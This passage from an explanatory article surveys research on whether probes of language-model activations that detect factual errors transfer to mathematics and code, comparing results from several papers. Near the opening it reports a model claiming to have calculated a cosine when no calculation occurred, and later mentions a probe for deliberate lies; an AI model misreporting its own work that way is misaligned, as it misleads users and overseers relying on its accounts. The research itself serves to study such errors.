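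When that decision goes wrong, an arithmetic error can resemble a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. The model's response to a request for the cosine of a large number sometimes included an answer and a claim to have calculated it, but Anthropic found no trace of any calculation.

### How the transfer test works

Understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours, so nobody can compare thousands of errors this way. Probes take much less work. If a probe trained on factual errors also catches errors in mathematics, the two kinds of error share at least some internal signal.

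The activation at one layer and one token is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. The test then works as follows:

1. A model answers questions from one task, such as TriviaQA, and the researchers mark the answers right or wrong.
2. They record an activation for each answer. As *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains, the usual choices are the last token and the average over the whole response.
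3. They find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. The simplest is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones.
4. They use this direction, unchanged, to score answers to a different task, and calculate the AUROC.
5. They subtract the AUROC of a detector that uses only the model's output probabilities.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. In trivia, right answers average (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1), so the direction from wrong to right is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number. In mathematics, right answers average (1, 3) and wrong ones (1, 1), so the direction is (0, 2). The trivia probe would then give right and wrong mathematical answers the same average score, and its AUROC would be about 0.5, even though the second number distinguishes them well. These two directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so their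 cosine similarity is 0. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and opposite ones −1.

The fifth step is needed because models often give wrong answers a lower probability than right ones, whatever the subject. A probe that detects this difference will transfer between tasks without revealing anything new.

Orgad and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing there instead of at the last token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

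When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between tasks, most scored above 0.5, but little of this advantage remained after they subtracted the score for output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. They concluded that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truth instead of a universal one. But probes trained on TriviaQA also transferred to mathematics, while those trained on mathematics did not transfer to TriviaQA, and they could not explain this.

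The subtraction makes the test stricter. If a trivia probe and the output probabilities both score 0.75 on mathematics, the difference is zero, even though wrong answers in both trivia and mathematics tend to have low probability. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a shared signal that only a probe can detect than against a shared signal of any kind. Orgad and colleagues also counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse as successful transfer, which made the scoring more lenient.

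Factual errors also differed from one another. Orgad and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question 30 times and trained further probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes were fairly good at identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

### Where transfer from facts breaks down

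In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer. They trained probes on seven datasets, using three models with at most 8 billion parameters. Probes for general knowledge worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The biology questions are also about facts, so transfer was poor between some sets of factual questions, not only between facts and mathematics.

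Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. More similar probes transferred better, but similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer (a correlation of 0.59).

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Even a similarity of 0.2 could therefore mean that two tasks share something, but it could also arise by chance, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

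Azizian and colleagues then trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, but the probes still transferred poorly. So did the best possible combination of the six separate directions. With the usual threshold, a probe applied to an unseen task classified an average of 34% of the wrong answers as correct, and only 52% of the right ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different types of task, although about 50 labelled examples were enough to find each one.

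In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other datasets. The probes read the activation at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table shows the AUROC for five of the six models they tested.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Countries of cities | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
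| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Probes trained on trivia questions did little or no better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness in different directions. However, the same probes did well on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, in most models even better than on TriviaQA itself, so arithmetic alone can't explain their failure on GSM8K.

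A more likely obstacle is that word problems take several steps. The models answered only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems correctly, which suggests they had little chance to write out their working. A model that writes out its working might produce a different signal.

The trivia direction also seems to measure confidence. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer, and these questions scored lowest. The direction may therefore reflect something like the "known answer" features in Haiku, although nobody has shown that they are the same.

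Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) controlled the number of steps directly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their question was slightly different, because their probes classify statements the model reads rather than answers it writes. The simplest statements were single facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and single sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52. Harder ones required counting or several operations.

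In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single sums caught factual errors in simple statements about cities almost perfectly. It scored 0.96, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to check the statement.

Transfer was poor for statements that require counting. One example is the statement that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. Judging it requires no more geography than judging the simple statements, but the model also has to count. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can judge without really counting, scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain a signal. Transfer was similarly poor in arithmetic, where a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

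Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when a model has to store intermediate results. They acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer, which may explain part of the drop in reliability.

Their results also show how a probe can do well for the wrong reason. In some early layers, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". It scored nearly all the false negated statements above the true ones, so it had probably learned something about the wording rather than truth. Orgad and colleagues' scoring rule would have counted this reversed ranking as excellent transfer. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

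### Does a model's own state contain anything extra?

A probe that predicts errors may only be measuring how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing two probes that predict whether a model, such as Llama, will answer a question correctly. One uses Llama's activations as it processes the question, and the other uses the activations of a different model, such as Gemma. If Gemma's activations predict Llama's errors equally well, the signal reflects the question rather than anything specific to Llama.

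On complete datasets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe could predict Llama's errors from Gemma's activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where only one model was right.

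There, a model's own activations gave a small advantage for facts. On TriviaQA, they raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, in four models, including one with 32 billion parameters. On MATH, they lowered it by 0.004 to 0.011. GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, showed no consistent advantage either, but that comparison rests on only about 140 to 220 disagreements for each pair of the smaller models, whereas MATH had at least 2,500.

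This contrast makes sense if recall depends on what a particular model retained, while a hard mathematics problem is hard for most models. Adam Kalai's birthday might be in one model's weights and not in another's, but both can infer the number of steps in a word problem from its text.

However, the advantage is small. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored about 0.49 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements, barely better than guessing. The probes also used activations from the question, before the model started its answer, so they cannot show whether activations reveal a reasoning error made partway through a solution. Ashuach and colleagues did not test code.

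### Hallucination neurons and the weak evidence on code

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual neurons, whose outputs make up part of a model's activations. Gao and others had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict errors on general-knowledge questions. Across six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Vaddi and Vaddi measured how much each neuron contributed to a model's internal state and trained a classifier that could use only a small selection of neurons.

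The classifier's average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain it was trained on, but 0.563 on a different one. The paper concludes from this that hallucination is not a single phenomenon with one neural signature.

The code results contribute little to that conclusion. The models had to decide whether existing code had a security vulnerability, and did not write any programs. Even a classifier trained on this task scored only 0.585 on it, so it is unsurprising that classifiers trained on code averaged just 0.507 on other domains.

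The average in the published table still drops from 0.823 within a domain to 0.590 between domains when code is left out. The remaining domains are general knowledge, law, finance, science and moral judgement; none is mathematics.

The drop could have other explanations. The tasks differ in format, from open questions to a choice between fixed labels. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured logical reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice, which could explain the result too. Some test sets were small, the smallest with 26 answers.

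Vaddi and Vaddi also found that the choice of neurons was unstable. When they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, two runs shared on average 46.7% of the neurons that either had selected. This makes it less surprising that classifiers for different domains selected different neurons. Switching off the selected neurons changed the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so although the neurons helped predict errors, there is no sign that they caused them.

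The signal can be much stronger when the model's task is to write code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming problems and read its activations before it wrote any code. A probe on these activations predicted whether the first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842.

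This probe was both trained and tested on code. It may have measured the difficulty of the problems, since Di Cicco did not compare it with a probe on another model's activations. The closest evidence on transfer to model-written programs is still CHORD, which did worst on code after training on the other tasks.

### The case for a shared signal

Some evidence suggests that the signals are partly shared. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Azizian and colleagues report that the predictions got worse on new kinds of question but remained fairly good.

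*Truth is Universal*, by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024), proposes handling negation with two directions, one for truth in general and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found both directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The two were about equally important at the layer Bürger's team studied, but the general one had become dominant by the middle layers. This supports a common truth direction for simple facts, as long as researchers look in the right layer.

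More varied training may also help. Poulis and colleagues describe 2024 work by Junteng Liu and others, in which probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks, but training on more than 40 datasets improved their transfer. Azizian and colleagues used only six training tasks, so their negative result does not rule this out. A more complex detector also did better than ordinary ones in CHORD's test on unseen tasks.

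*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that a model can have some directions that indicate truth across many domains and others that work in only one, so a probe trained on one domain may rely on either kind. In the paper, a version of cosine similarity that adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction accounts for at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for about a third in Azizian and colleagues' experiment. The two papers used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that ordinary cosine similarity between probes is a poor guide to what tasks have in common.

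Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for deliberate lies in a 1.5-billion-parameter model transferred perfectly between geography, history and science, with an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair. It acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure that the lies in all three subjects shared.

### Why failed transfer does not prove separate mechanisms

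The clearest warning against reading too much into failed transfer between tasks comes from moving detectors between models. When Deng and colleagues moved ordinary detectors to a new model, the scores fell almost to chance, even on questions from the same datasets. A direction that indicates a probable error in one model has no particular meaning in another, so the drop does not show that Llama and Qwen get trivia questions wrong for different reasons.

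Azizian and colleagues found that a model's activations form separate clusters for different tasks, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with the difference between clusters. A probe trained on only one cluster may therefore rely on a direction that separates right from wrong answers only in that cluster, even if a common signal also exists.

Poulis and colleagues found that the signal emerges in early or middle layers for simple facts and in later layers for arithmetic. A test that uses the same layer for both tasks could therefore miss a signal the tasks share.

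Differences in error rates between domains can also distort scores that depend on a threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the answers about science were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of the answers to common-sense questions. A threshold chosen for a domain with many errors flagged far too many common-sense answers, and the F1 there was only 0.06. The paper attributes most of its transfer failures to these different error rates. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

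Errors in trivia and algebra could have a common cause even if their signals inside the model are separate. Training that rewards guesses could make a model answer too readily in both, while its activations still represent a doubtful date and a doubtful equation differently. Conversely, a shared signal of low confidence would not mean that the date and the equation went wrong in the same way.

Interventions can give stronger evidence about causes than probes can. When Anthropic changed Haiku's "known answer" features, the model invented a fact where it had previously refused to answer. To test whether errors in facts, mathematics and code share a cause, a similar experiment would change the same features while a model worked on each type of task, and count wrong answers and refusals separately for each.

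Most of the models in these probe studies had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, with the main exceptions being the 32-billion-parameter models in two studies and Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model had the most consistent signal across factual datasets, which suggests that larger models may represent correctness more uniformly, but its trivia probe scored exactly at chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also included a model trained to reason, but they prompted it like the others and read its activations before it began generating text. Today's leading models write long drafts and often correct themselves, so the most useful place to look for a signal may be in the middle of that reasoning.
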